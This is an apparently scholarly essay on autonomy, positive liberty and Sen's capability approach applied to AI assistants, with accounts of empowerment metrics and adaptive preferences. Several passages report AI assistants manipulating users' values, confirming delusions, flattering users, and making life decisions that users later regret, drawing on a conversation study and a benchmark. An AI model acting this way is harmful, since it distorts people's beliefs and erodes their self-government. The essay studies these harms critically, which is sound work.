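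Berlin also accepted more of the reasoning than people often suppose. He granted that I may know what is good for someone who does not know it herself, and that it may even be right to force her, for the sake of public health, for example. He rejected the further claim that she has therefore chosen it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation." A doctor who straps down a delirious patient can say that she is overriding his wishes and has good reason to. If she says instead that his real self is asking for the straps, she no longer counts his protests as evidence of what he wants.

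One way to block the argument is to define freedom independently of what a person actually desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of negative liberty say that being free means that nobody prevents you from doing whatever you might want to do. The drawback is that they can't describe the smoker who races to the tobacconist as lacking any freedom.

Taylor wanted to stop the argument at a later step. He accepted a version of the first three steps, and he accepted that a person can be wrong about her purposes, but he denied that this makes an authority right about them. He thought that people who know us well and are wiser than we are may be able to advise us, but that no official body could have a doctrine or technique for correcting us, because people differ in what it takes to realize themselves. An AI assistant may have the sort of knowledge a friend has,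 since people tell it about their marriages and illnesses. But it also resembles the official body, because one company trains it and it advises millions of people at once.

### Self-government without a true self

Other philosophers have tried to explain self-government without appealing to a real self that somebody else could speak for. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he gives in to the craving, he does what he most strongly desires at that moment, but his will is not the one he wants. On this kind of view, a person governs herself when she acts on desires that she endorses at the higher level, and nobody has to decide whether those desires are good.

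It is not clear why the higher-order desire should represent the person. It is another desire, so we could ask whether she endorses it, and so on without end. Someone else may also have planted it in her. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account in the 1970s, therefore required the endorsement to arise independently, not through manipulation or deceit. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus lost liberty but kept his autonomy, as Dana does in the cigarette case.

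John Christman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, holds that positive liberty depends on how a person came to want something, not on what she wants. The entry's example is a Muslim woman who espouses her family's fundamentalist doctrines. She lacks positive liberty if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform, but has it if she knew of other reasonable options, could have taken them, and weighed them rationally. In either case, forcing her to live differently cannot make her freer, which is how Christman hopes to escape Berlin's paradox.

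Relational accounts hold that a person's autonomy depends on her relations with others. Some claim only that people learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement through other people. Other accounts treat relating to others as part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), argued that a person whose circumstances put others in control of her life is not autonomous, even if she has reflected on her situation and likes it. Her condition is close to the view that depending on someone else's goodwill is itself a loss of freedom. Andrea Westlund, in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), argued that autonomy depends on whether a person is disposed to answer for her commitments when someone challenges them. Joseph Raz also made having a range of worthwhile options a condition of autonomy.

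These accounts can disagree about a single case, though none of them depends on whether the person chose well. Suppose Farah leaves her partner after months of conversations with an assistant that called him a narcissist. She wants to leave and endorses that desire, so by Frankfurt's test alone she governs herself. Dworkin and Christman would ask whether the assistant misled her, and whether she would disown the desire if she saw how it had formed. Westlund would ask whether she can defend the decision to her sister or can only repeat the word "narcissist". Oshana would ask how much the assistant now controls her life.

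Christman's test still has some of the old danger, because to say what Farah would think if she looked clearly at her own past, an observer has to imagine a better-informed Farah and speak for her. But the worst the observer can conclude is that she isn't governing herself, and that doesn't give anyone permission to take over.

### More options, less direction

An assistant can give a person more options while weakening her control over what she does. Suppose Farah often quarrels with her brother and writes to him afterwards. On her own she can think of two messages, an apology and a complaint, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant then offers her eight drafts, ranging in tone from cold to tearful. She could send any of them, so her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

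At first she reads the drafts and picks one. Later she just asks the assistant which one to send, and sends it. Her empowerment is still 3 bits because she could send any of the eight. If the assistant recommends each draft equally often, her effective empowerment may also be 3 bits, because an observer who saw which button she pressed could tell which message her brother received. Her effective empowerment drops to zero if the designer counts the recommendation as part of the state of the world, since anyone who knew the recommendation would know what she was about to do. But it would also drop to zero if she had decided the night before and written her decision in a diary that also counted as part of the state, so the formula doesn't distinguish her own plan from the assistant's instruction.

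Goal-attainment power does better here. Suppose each of the eight possible goals is to send a different message, ignore delay, and set ζ = 2. If Farah would send whatever the assistant picked, and neither of them took account of what she wanted, she would attain each goal with probability 1/8. Her power would be log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits, compared with 3 bits if she chose for herself. So the measure can detect deference if the model of her behaviour predicts it, but it can't detect a change in what she wants. If the assistant gradually makes her prefer the icy message, but she would still send another if she wanted to, her power is 3 bits both before and after.

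Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that we should expect this sort of change from assistants that serve people's intentions. They say safety researchers usually treat a person's intention as a fixed target, even though the assistant helps shape it. A system that aims to satisfy people can serve the wants they have, or it can move them towards wants that are easier to satisfy, without seeking power or lying. They conclude that preserving agency has to be a separate objective, with its own penalty for loss of agency, because an assistant that merely infers what people want will tend to erode their control over their future.

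They support this with simulations in which learning programs recommend actions to simulated people, truthfully and without coercion. Small random biases grew over repeated interactions. When the programs could also influence people's values, goals changed drastically, even though that influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences in the simulations. The results show that people can gradually lose agency under mild assumptions. No real people took part, so the simulations can't show how fast this happens outside the model, or whether friends and ordinary second thoughts would limit it.

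The argument appears to favour a goal-agnostic assistant, which has no estimate of a person's wants that it could satisfy by changing them. But such an assistant still affects what people want by talking to them. Mitelut and colleagues also hold that AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves agency, because people are easily misled into feeling in control. They may be right, but their view also brings back the fourth step of Berlin's argument, with a machine as the one who knows better.

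### What happens in real conversations

The largest body of evidence so far comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is an exercise concept of freedom with accurate beliefs added, and it has little to do with empowerment measured in bits. Under this definition, a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered, and losing the skill of navigating by the stars is not disempowering if you have GPS.

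A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. The potential for a distorted view of reality was severe when an assistant confirmed a user's delusions. Users who systematically left moral judgements, or decisions across many parts of life, to the assistant had severe potential for distorted values or actions.

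Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In many of the worrying cases, people asked what to say to a partner or a parent, received a complete script and apparently used it word for word. Some came back to say that "it wasn't me" and that they regretted using the script.

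Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm of this sort, in which people acted against their own values, in 0.018 per cent of conversations. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something seldom return to tell the assistant. That is a reasonable point about missed cases, but false alarms would make the figures too high. If the classifiers wrongly marked one conversation in 5,000, the rate of false alarms alone would exceed the reported rate of regretted actions. In validation, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-point scale.

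How people rated the conversations may matter more than how often disempowerment occurred. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had come to believe false things. The share was well below average where people had made value judgements, or acted, against their own values, and the markers in those cases often included regret. This gives some support to Taylor's claim that people can be wrong about their own freedom, at least when the error is about facts. A company that trains an assistant on such ratings may also reward behaviour that weakens self-direction. But when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's own models for scoring answers on 360 invented prompts, selecting the highest-scoring answers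 did not much change the rate of disempowering ones.

The study can't show whether Farah would have governed herself better without an assistant, because it has no comparison group and follows conversations, not people. Among the 1.5 million conversations, it detected no case in which someone had actually come to hold values that weren't her own. The researchers rightly take no comfort from this, since their method can detect such a case only if the person notices the change and says so. A single transcript wouldn't reveal a person whose purposes had changed without her noticing, which is the hardest case for every theory of autonomy.

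### What assistants do when someone tests them

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistants instead of observing the users. It defines agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape her future by taking action in her environment, and tests six behaviours that should support it. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model marked the replies of 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting for specified faults.

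| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What costs the assistant points | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | Guessing instead of asking | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit such as money | Steering the user towards the benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | Letting it pass | 39.6% |
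| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a life decision and promises to follow it | Making the decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Agreeing to it | 33.0% |

The differences between behaviours matter more than the averages. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user, with 59.5 per cent, and worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1 per cent. xAI's models scored 17.8 and 52.0 per cent on the same behaviours. An assistant that does as it is told will respect a user's unusual values but will also make her decisions for her if she asks, while one that pushes back will return decisions to her but argue with her about what she cares about. Either can appear to support self-government if we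 examine only one of these behaviours.

The marking also assumes answers to questions that philosophers dispute. Someone who cares more about palindromes than about salary could be making the kind of mistake Taylor had in mind, but an assistant loses points for steering her towards the salary. Someone who knows she decides badly under stress and, on reflection, wants to delegate may be autonomous by Dworkin's standard, but an assistant loses points for doing as she asks. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours rest on contestable assumptions and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

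They also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the marking model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The model therefore matched the average human score better than most individuals did, but people agreed little with one another. Each test is a single invented message in English, and the 25 assistants date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark shows what those assistants did when given the chance to support or weaken a person's control. Finding out whether anyone ended up with more or less control would take a trial with real users.

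### Guidance without paternalism

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish but recognize that this could become paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help bring their current behavior into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. Consented guidance adds an assistant to Frankfurt's picture of the self, and it fits Dana's case well when she asks the robot to lock up her cigarettes.

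It suits her less well at midnight two days later, when she tells the robot to open the door. She may sincerely say that she has thought it over and would rather smoke. If the robot keeps the door shut because she told it on Monday to ignore such requests, it needs only a rule about which of her instructions counts, not a theory of her real self, and she could have agreed to that rule in advance. Even so, it is now coercing her. By Berlin's distinction, what she said on Monday may justify the coercion, but the robot's makers shouldn't claim that she isn't being coerced because the real Dana wants the door shut. A rule that opened the door after an hour's wait would leave the final decision to her and might be enough to defeat a craving.

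Consent also has to pass the tests that other desires do. If Farah authorizes an assistant to guide her after it has spent months telling her how well it understands her, her consent may be a product of the influence it is meant to authorize. The assistant could try to check this by examining how she came to trust it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Ian Carter with a liberal objection to such checks, which is that respecting people means viewing them from the outside and taking their choices at face value. On this view, it can be right to deliberately ignore someone's inner obstacles, and a machine that inspected Farah's motives before taking her word for anything would be treating her as a patient.

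Limits on the assistant's own conduct are easier to defend. It can refrain from flattering Farah, from calling a man a narcissist when it has heard only one side of a quarrel, and from presenting a guess as a certainty. It can also mention an option she seems to have overlooked. These rules follow from Dworkin's and Christman's concern with manipulation and ignorance, and applying them doesn't require working out what Farah truly wants. Like the ban on closing off options that were open to Dana, they restrict the means an assistant may use without settling what it should maximize.

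These limits don't require the assistant to withhold its opinion. If Farah asks whether she should leave and the assistant only asks her questions, she may reasonably feel managed. Taylor's wise friend would tell her what he thought and why, and how much he didn't know. If she then asked him to write the letter, he would probably want to hear what she meant to say. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, putting immediate safety ahead of empowerment. Where that means acting against what the person says she wants, it is paternalism, though it may well be right.

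## From 1979: Sen's capability approach and what people have reason to value

Charles Taylor's comparison of Britain with Albania suggests that options need weights, but it leaves open where the weights come from. Amartya Sen reached the same problem from economics. In a lecture at Stanford University in May 1979, he asked what people who want more equality should try to make equal. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, argued that the leading answers of the day all leave out something important, which is what people are able to do.

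### Neither satisfaction nor goods

Utilitarians judge a distribution by the total satisfaction it produces. Others hold that everyone should be equally satisfied. The philosopher John Rawls looked instead at primary goods, the things that any rational person would presumably want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Sen tested these views on a case in which two people, A and B, share an income. A is disabled and gets half as much satisfaction as B from any given amount of money.

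Sen gave no figures, so this example assumes a total income of 100. An income of y gives A a satisfaction of √y and B a satisfaction of 2√y, so each extra unit of income adds less satisfaction than the one before.

| Rule | A's income | B's income | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total satisfaction | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Equal satisfaction | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
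| Equal primary goods, with only income to share | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The utilitarian rule gives B more because B turns money into satisfaction more efficiently, so A has less money as well as a disability. Rawls's rule ignores the disability. Equal satisfaction favours A, but only while he is discontented. Suppose he has a cheerful temperament that adds 7.1 to his satisfaction whatever his income. With 50 each, he and B now both have a satisfaction of 14.1, so he no longer gets extra money under the rule, although he can't get about any better than before.

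Sen argued that if A still has a claim to help, it must rest on his inability to move about. Sen called being able to move about a basic capability, along with being able to meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. Rawls had defended leaving disability aside, arguing that hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that the problem isn't confined to hard cases, since people's needs also vary with climate, work and body size.

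This is a strong argument against relying on satisfaction or goods alone, but a weaker one for replacing them with capability. Sen said that his criticisms would stand even if people rejected his alternative. The criticisms already apply to machines, since an assistant that learns only from its users' ratings might find nothing to do for a cheerful man who can't leave his house.

### From a bus fare to a week's outings

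Sen's usual example is a bicycle, which gives most people transport but not someone who has no legs, even if she finds it delightful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that what a person can do with her resources depends on her body, her surroundings and the society she lives in, which writers on capability call conversion factors. Her resources and these factors together determine her capability set, and what she chooses from it becomes her achieved functioning.

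Suppose Grace and Hugo each have £30 a week to spend on travel, and each could go to an evening class, a choir practice or a friend's house. Grace takes the bus, which costs £10 for each outing. Hugo uses a wheelchair and the bus has no ramp, so he needs an adapted taxi at £30. Grace can afford any selection of the three outings, including none, which gives her 2³ = 8 possible weeks. Hugo can afford one outing or none, which gives him four, so his capability set is smaller than Grace's even though they have the same amount to spend.

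Another £60 a week would give Hugo the same eight weeks as Grace, and so would a ramp on the bus, without any change in his income. Either resources or conversion factors may be easier to change, so someone who wants to help Hugo has to look at both. A robot that measures what he can actually bring about will account for both automatically, which is a point of agreement with Sen.

The same gap between means and capabilities appears when comparing countries. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compared national income per head in 1984 with life expectancy at birth. South Africa had an income of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Life expectancy is an achievement rather than a freedom, but Sen thought it a fair guide to the freedom to live long, because people who can live longer typically choose to.

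### Fasting and starving

Grace and Hugo may both spend the whole week at home with a book, though only Grace could have gone out. Their functionings are alike, and it isn't obvious why we should care about Grace's extra option. Standard consumer theory gives no reason to care, because in that theory a shopper who can still get her favourite bundle of goods is just as well off when everything else disappears from the shops.

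Sen replies that choosing is itself part of a good life. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the first has turned food down. We can show this difference by writing x/S for choosing x from the menu S. Going without food when it is available is then a different functioning from going without when it isn't. Sen calls functionings described this way "refined".

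This conflicts with a common test of rational choice. If someone picks x from a menu, the test requires her to pick x again from any shorter menu that still contains it. A woman who could have a proper dinner, a crust of bread or nothing may choose nothing. If dinner is no longer an option, she may eat the crust. She fails the test, but her choice is sensible, because skipping only a crust would not have been the fast she wanted.

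Sen's example of fasting and starving favours empowerment over effective empowerment as a measure. If a woman can either eat or go without, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment in this part of her life, and if there is no food she has none. But if she never breaks her fast, her effective empowerment is zero in both cases. The example also counts against an assistant that aims only to give people what they want, because once it was certain that she would fast, it would have no reason to keep food in the house.

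Sen separates the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being. Someone could therefore accept that the option of eating dinner makes the fasting woman freer, but think that this extra freedom matters very little.

### Well-being, agency and process

People sometimes choose things that are bad for them because they care about something else. Sen therefore distinguishes well-being, which concerns a person as someone who may benefit, from agency, which concerns her as someone who judges and acts. Both can be viewed as freedom or as achievement. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, applies the resulting four descriptions to Gandhi's fast of 1932 against untouchability and against a British plan for separate electorates for untouchables:

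- Gandhi had the freedom to be well nourished and chose not to be (well-being freedom).
- He was in fact poorly nourished (well-being achievement).
- He was able to put a moral cause ahead of his own health (agency freedom).
- Among other things, he brought about a brief rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar (agency achievement).

An assistant that considered only Gandhi's well-being would have urged him to eat, while one that considered only his agency might have handled his letters to the press and let him die. Wells explains that Sen treats well-being and agency as perspectives that bring out different information about a case, not as rival definitions. Using both can help show what an assistant has left out, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when they conflict.

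Sen also separates the opportunity aspect of freedom, meaning the valuable states a person has access to, from its process aspect. The process aspect covers how things come about, including whether the procedure is fair and whether others interfere with her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with life expectancy. Women tend to live longer than men for largely biological reasons, so a government that cared only about an equal capability for long life would favour men in health care. Sen objects that this would override claims of fairness.

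The process aspect also gives Sen a reason to object when a robot locks one of Dana's rooms to open five others. He counts every inability as a lack of freedom, but he finds something "especially obnoxious" in one person deliberately violating another's freedom, so his broad view is compatible with a ban on obstruction.

### Who holds the levers

For Sen, freedom doesn't always require people to control things themselves. Suppose a patient is unconscious, and her doctors withhold a treatment because they know she would have refused it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. Sen holds that they are serving her liberty. The police do the same for someone who doesn't want to be mugged, even though the police control what happens on the street. Both cases count as serving liberty because the outcome is what the person would have chosen.

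In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, G. A. Cohen criticized Sen for using "capability" in two senses. The broader sense covered everything that goods do for people before producing any satisfaction, including benefits people receive without doing anything. The narrower sense was a kind of freedom. Cohen said the narrower sense gave capability an "athletic" character, as if a life could go well only through active choice. It would follow that a robot that keeps the house warm while its owner sleeps has done nothing a capability theorist should value.

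Sen replied that he had never intended athleticism, and that other people's choices can greatly enlarge what a person is able to achieve. Pettit (2001) developed this reply in *Capability and Freedom*. On his reading of Sen, a person is free only if her preference is decisive, meaning that she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B. If it were enough for her preference to be satisfied, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. Her preference can be decisive even when someone else acts on it, so the sleeper is free with respect to the heating if the robot would have left it off had she wanted a cold house.

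Pettit's account answers the charge about exertion, but one of Sen's favourite examples, "freedom from malaria", may fail its test. When a government clears a district of malaria, the people who live there are much better off, but their preferences don't decide whether they have the disease, since anyone who wanted it could no longer get it at home. Wells thinks Cohen's complaint about the phrase rests on a misreading, because Sen doesn't use "freedom" to mean individual control. If Wells is right, Sen's freedom includes some benefits that we shouldn't expect a measure of control to capture.

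Insisting on capability also has a drawback. If people are free to go without food or medical care, some will, and they will fare worse than if somebody had made sure they got it. Pettit thinks the stronger case for accepting this drawback is that people should not depend on the favour of whoever provides for them, a claim that became a dispute of its own.

### What "reason to value" adds

For Sen, capability is the freedom to lead the kinds of lives people "have reason to value". This definition lets us disregard options that nobody has reason to care about and include options that a person doesn't currently want, perhaps because she gave up hoping for them.

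Sen's point, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that a tenth brand of washing powder does not add to freedom in the way the right to vote does. Clearing malaria can enlarge people's capability by improving the options they have, even if it adds no new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly notes that nobody can call an option trivial once and for all. If one washing liquid turned out to damage people's health, the choice between brands would matter.

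In Sen's figures for England and Wales between 1901 and 1960, life expectancy rose fastest in the decades of the two world wars, by six and a half to seven years in each, compared with one to about four years in the other decades. Sen credits the wartime distribution of food and medical care. Rationing limited what people could buy, but it probably helped many of them live longer, which Sen considers a more important freedom than a wider choice of goods.

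Somebody has to judge what people have reason to value. In 1979 Sen said only that the weights would depend partly on a society's conventions. He later left the judgment to public discussion and democratic decision, and declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. Robeyns (2017) writes in *Critiques and Debates* that, in Sen's view, the people a policy will affect should decide which capabilities count for it.

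The economist Robert Sugden thought this dangerous. Comparing Sen with John Stuart Mill, he objected that society, or a theorist, could judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty on that basis. A majority might decide, after a fair debate, that nobody has reason to value an evening at a slot machine. Sugden thinks more opportunity is good for people because it lets them satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have. Few views in economics come closer to the reasoning behind a goal-agnostic assistant. But such an assistant still faces the old difficulty, because a panel of ten small lights also provides for preferences that someone might turn out to have.

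Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that the objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, which Sen too would criticize for leaving too little room for liberty, but has less force against a broad reading. Sen's remarks on agency and process favour the broad reading, because they give him reasons to object when officials force a good life on someone. Mill's theory is not a simple alternative, because Sen (2006), in *Reason, Freedom and Well-being*, finds tensions within it that make it hard to adopt whole, though he acknowledges Mill's influence on him.

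Giving an option a low weight is also different from forbidding it. A council that builds a library but no casino has not stopped anyone from gambling. But because money and time are limited, whoever sets the weights still decides whose wishes go unmet, so a milder form of Sugden's worry remains.

The worry changes when the weights belong to an assistant that works for one person. Public debate is a sensible way to decide how to spend public money, but it would be odd for Hugo's neighbours to vote on whether his robot should help him get to choir practice. If the people affected should decide, then Hugo should, at least where nobody else is affected. What he has reason to value would then be what he still values after thinking about it. But if a company chooses one set of weights for millions of users, outsiders are again deciding, and users can't argue with the company as citizens can with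 a council.

### Capability sets and reachable states

Empowerment and a person's capability set differ first in what they contain. The functionings in a capability set are states and activities of the person, while the reachable states that empowerment measures can be states of anything. Sen might welcome some of this breadth, because empowerment can include Gandhi's effect on an electoral plan, which belongs to his agency and not to his well-being. But it equally includes a person's effect on patterns of light.

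Empowerment also misses some of what Sen counts. Suppose a robot cures a woman of a constant dull ache that never stopped her doing anything. Before the cure, every state she could reach included the ache, and now none of them do. The number of reachable states is the same, so her empowerment hasn't changed, but she plainly has a better life open to her. Malaria is a less clear case. People with a fever can do less, so a robot that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to prevent the disease. But it would be protecting people's ability to do things, not preventing malaria because it is bad to be ill.

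The weights differ too. If a woman gains the vote, and can support either of two candidates or stay at home, she gains log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If her shop goes from one washing powder to ten, she gains log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, about twice as much. Comparing the vote with the tenth powder alone makes the measure seem to agree with Sen, but that powder adds only log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = 0.15 bits because there were already nine.

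A capability set consists of combinations, which matters because people often can't have two good things at once. Hugo can go to his class or to choir practice, but not both in the same week. A checklist of what he can do would look the same as Grace's, even though she has eight combinations open to her and he has four. Empowerment reflects this difference, provided that the state at the end of the week records where each of them has been. Grace has log₂ 8 = 3 bits and Hugo has log₂ 4 = 2.

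Goal-attainment power may miss the difference between Hugo and Grace. Suppose the designer lists four goals: going to the class, going to choir practice, seeing the friend and staying in all week. Heitzig and Potham's formula considers each goal separately, and Hugo can attain any one of them for certain. If delay doesn't matter, he and Grace both score log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the robot detects no disadvantage that a ramp could remove. The difference appears only if the designer makes each of the eight possible weeks a separate goal, which raises Grace's score to 3 bits and leaves Hugo's at 2. That list doubles in length with each added activity, so ten outings make 1,024 possible weeks.

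An unconscious patient can't act, so her empowerment is zero whether or not the doctors respect her wishes. If we measure from the week before, when she could still sign a form accepting or refusing the treatment, she has 1 bit as long as the doctors will obey the form. But she may never have signed one, and the doctors may know her wishes from her sister. For Sen, they can still serve her liberty by following those wishes, even without her having control. This doesn't count as empowerment, because no choice she made about the treatment affects the result.

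Goal-attainment power is closer to Pettit's version of Sen, since it depends on whether the person would attain each possible goal if that goal were hers. But it leaves out whether she has reason to value any of the goals.

### What an empowering assistant can take from Sen

Sen's approach gives good reasons to prefer an empowerment-based assistant to its main rivals. He would object to a machine that closed every option except the one its user wanted, and to one that treated the user's contentment as proof that all was well. He would also want the assistant to consider what each user can do, given their body and surroundings, rather than what equipment it has provided.

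Sen rejects the claim that more options always mean more freedom. His position implies that an assistant cannot improve people's lives without some view of which options are worth having. In his 1987 lecture, he calls the weighting of capabilities "inescapably evaluational". A designer who gives every reachable state the same weight is also making an evaluation, one that probably no one would accept on reflection.

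Sen's approach does not require a complete ranking, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people who think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as a unit of health. They all prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy. If offered three units of literacy in exchange for one of health, the first person would accept, the second would be indifferent and the other two would refuse. The group can act together on the first choice but needs to discuss the second further.

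A robot that is unsure of Hugo's weights could proceed in much the same way. It can clear the path to his front gate before it finds him a tenth washing powder, because no weighting he is likely to hold would put the powder first. It would have to ask him whether to spend his savings on a lighter wheelchair or on singing lessons, because those two are closer in value.

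## From 1983: preferences adapted to narrow options

Asking Hugo what he values helps only if the robot can trust his answers. Someone who has gone without outings for years may sincerely say that she never cared for them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that a person has them because she lacks alternatives and would perhaps have wanted something else if she'd had them.

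### The fox and the grapes

Elster took the idea from La Fontaine's version of a fable by Aesop. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would find no loss of welfare if somebody fenced the fox off from the grapes, because the fox doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he thinks he can't have them, so his preference does little to justify the fence. Elster asked why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, if people adjust their wants to fit the arrangements.

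La Fontaine's fox deceives himself about the grapes, which are ripe. But his preference would still be adaptive if he had stopped wanting them without any false belief about their taste. Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, which Elster called character planning. Adaptation happens without the person's awareness, and it tends to make people give up more than they need to. It also usually works by making them think less of what they can't have, whereas people who plan their character are more likely to look for the good in what they can get.

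These are only typical differences, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found three ways of reading Elster's line between the two, none of which works:

- Adaptation has causes, while planning is something a person does. But planning has causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the way most people come to want food or sleep, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy.
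- In adaptation, drives shape a person's preferences, while in planning she shapes them herself according to what she wants to want. But consider a wife, in an example from Marilyn Friedman, who wants to have only obedient desires and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. It is her higher-order preference that does the damage, and she might govern herself better by acting on her dislike of the dishes.

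Colburn himself proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the explanation of the preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't say "I think these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on thinking that they are sour. A fox who had deliberately learned to like blackberries could explain how he came to like them and still like them. Someone can also know why she is hungry and stay hungry. Colburn's proposal is close to John Christman's question about whether a person would disown a desire once she saw how it had formed.

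The proposal handles the fox well, but long-standing adaptations may be harder for it. A woman who lost interest in travel because she could never afford it may cheerfully admit this thirty years later and still not want to travel. If her preference no longer depends on her not knowing its cause, it seems to pass Colburn's test, although it has the kind of origin that worried Elster.

### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

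Sen used the same phenomenon to argue against measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are. In *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985), he distinguishes between being content, desiring something and valuing it. A person can learn to be happy without something she still values. She may also stop desiring it, because she has no hope of getting it and fears disappointment. The downtrodden, he writes, "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people desire with easy confidence. What matters is what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

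Adaptation can therefore be more or less deep. If a woman is content without an education, asking whether she would like one may be enough to learn that she would. If she has stopped wanting one, somebody would have to ask whether she thinks it is worth having. If she no longer thinks so, nothing in her present attitudes shows the loss, and only reflection or experience could reveal it.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) appear to have published the original results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen gives the figures for widows and widowers in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In the table below, the first row is the third row minus the second.

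| Reported health | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" | 45.6% | 0% |
| Either | 48.5% | 2.5% |

Nearly all of the gap is in the category that depends most on a person's own judgement, "indifferent" health. About as many widows as widowers said they were ill, but no widow described her health as indifferent. Sen attributes this to widows having come to expect so little that they did not see poor health as something to report.

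He is probably right that widows in Bengal were less healthy a year after the famine than the figures suggest. But the figures come from people's answers, not medical examinations, and a result of exactly zero raises doubts about how the interviewers put the question, or whether sons sometimes answered for their mothers. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen himself shows how easily this kind of survey misleads. He discusses one that found more men than women had died in the famine of 1943, which fuller data did not support. The interviewers had asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives had died. Most of those people seem to have been women, and a married woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, because she has a husband.

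Sen's case doesn't rest on that survey alone. Observers had reported that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer about her family's welfare instead. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare didn't apply in such societies. Sen replied that being undernourished is bad for a woman whether or not she thinks in those terms, and that inequalities often survive "precisely by making allies out of the deprived". He also thought that such perceptions change with politics and paid work. Widows' perceptions may have changed, since by 2004 older widows across India were reporting more illness than widowers.

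### History, content or flourishing

Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference adaptive in a troubling way. Elster and Colburn look at how the preference formed. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), points out that children may want to fly like birds and later drop the idea, and are probably better off for it. She contrasts this with Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala and did not protest, although women there did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma and the children both adjusted to what was possible, perhaps without noticing, so how their preferences formed doesn't by itself explain why only her case is troubling.

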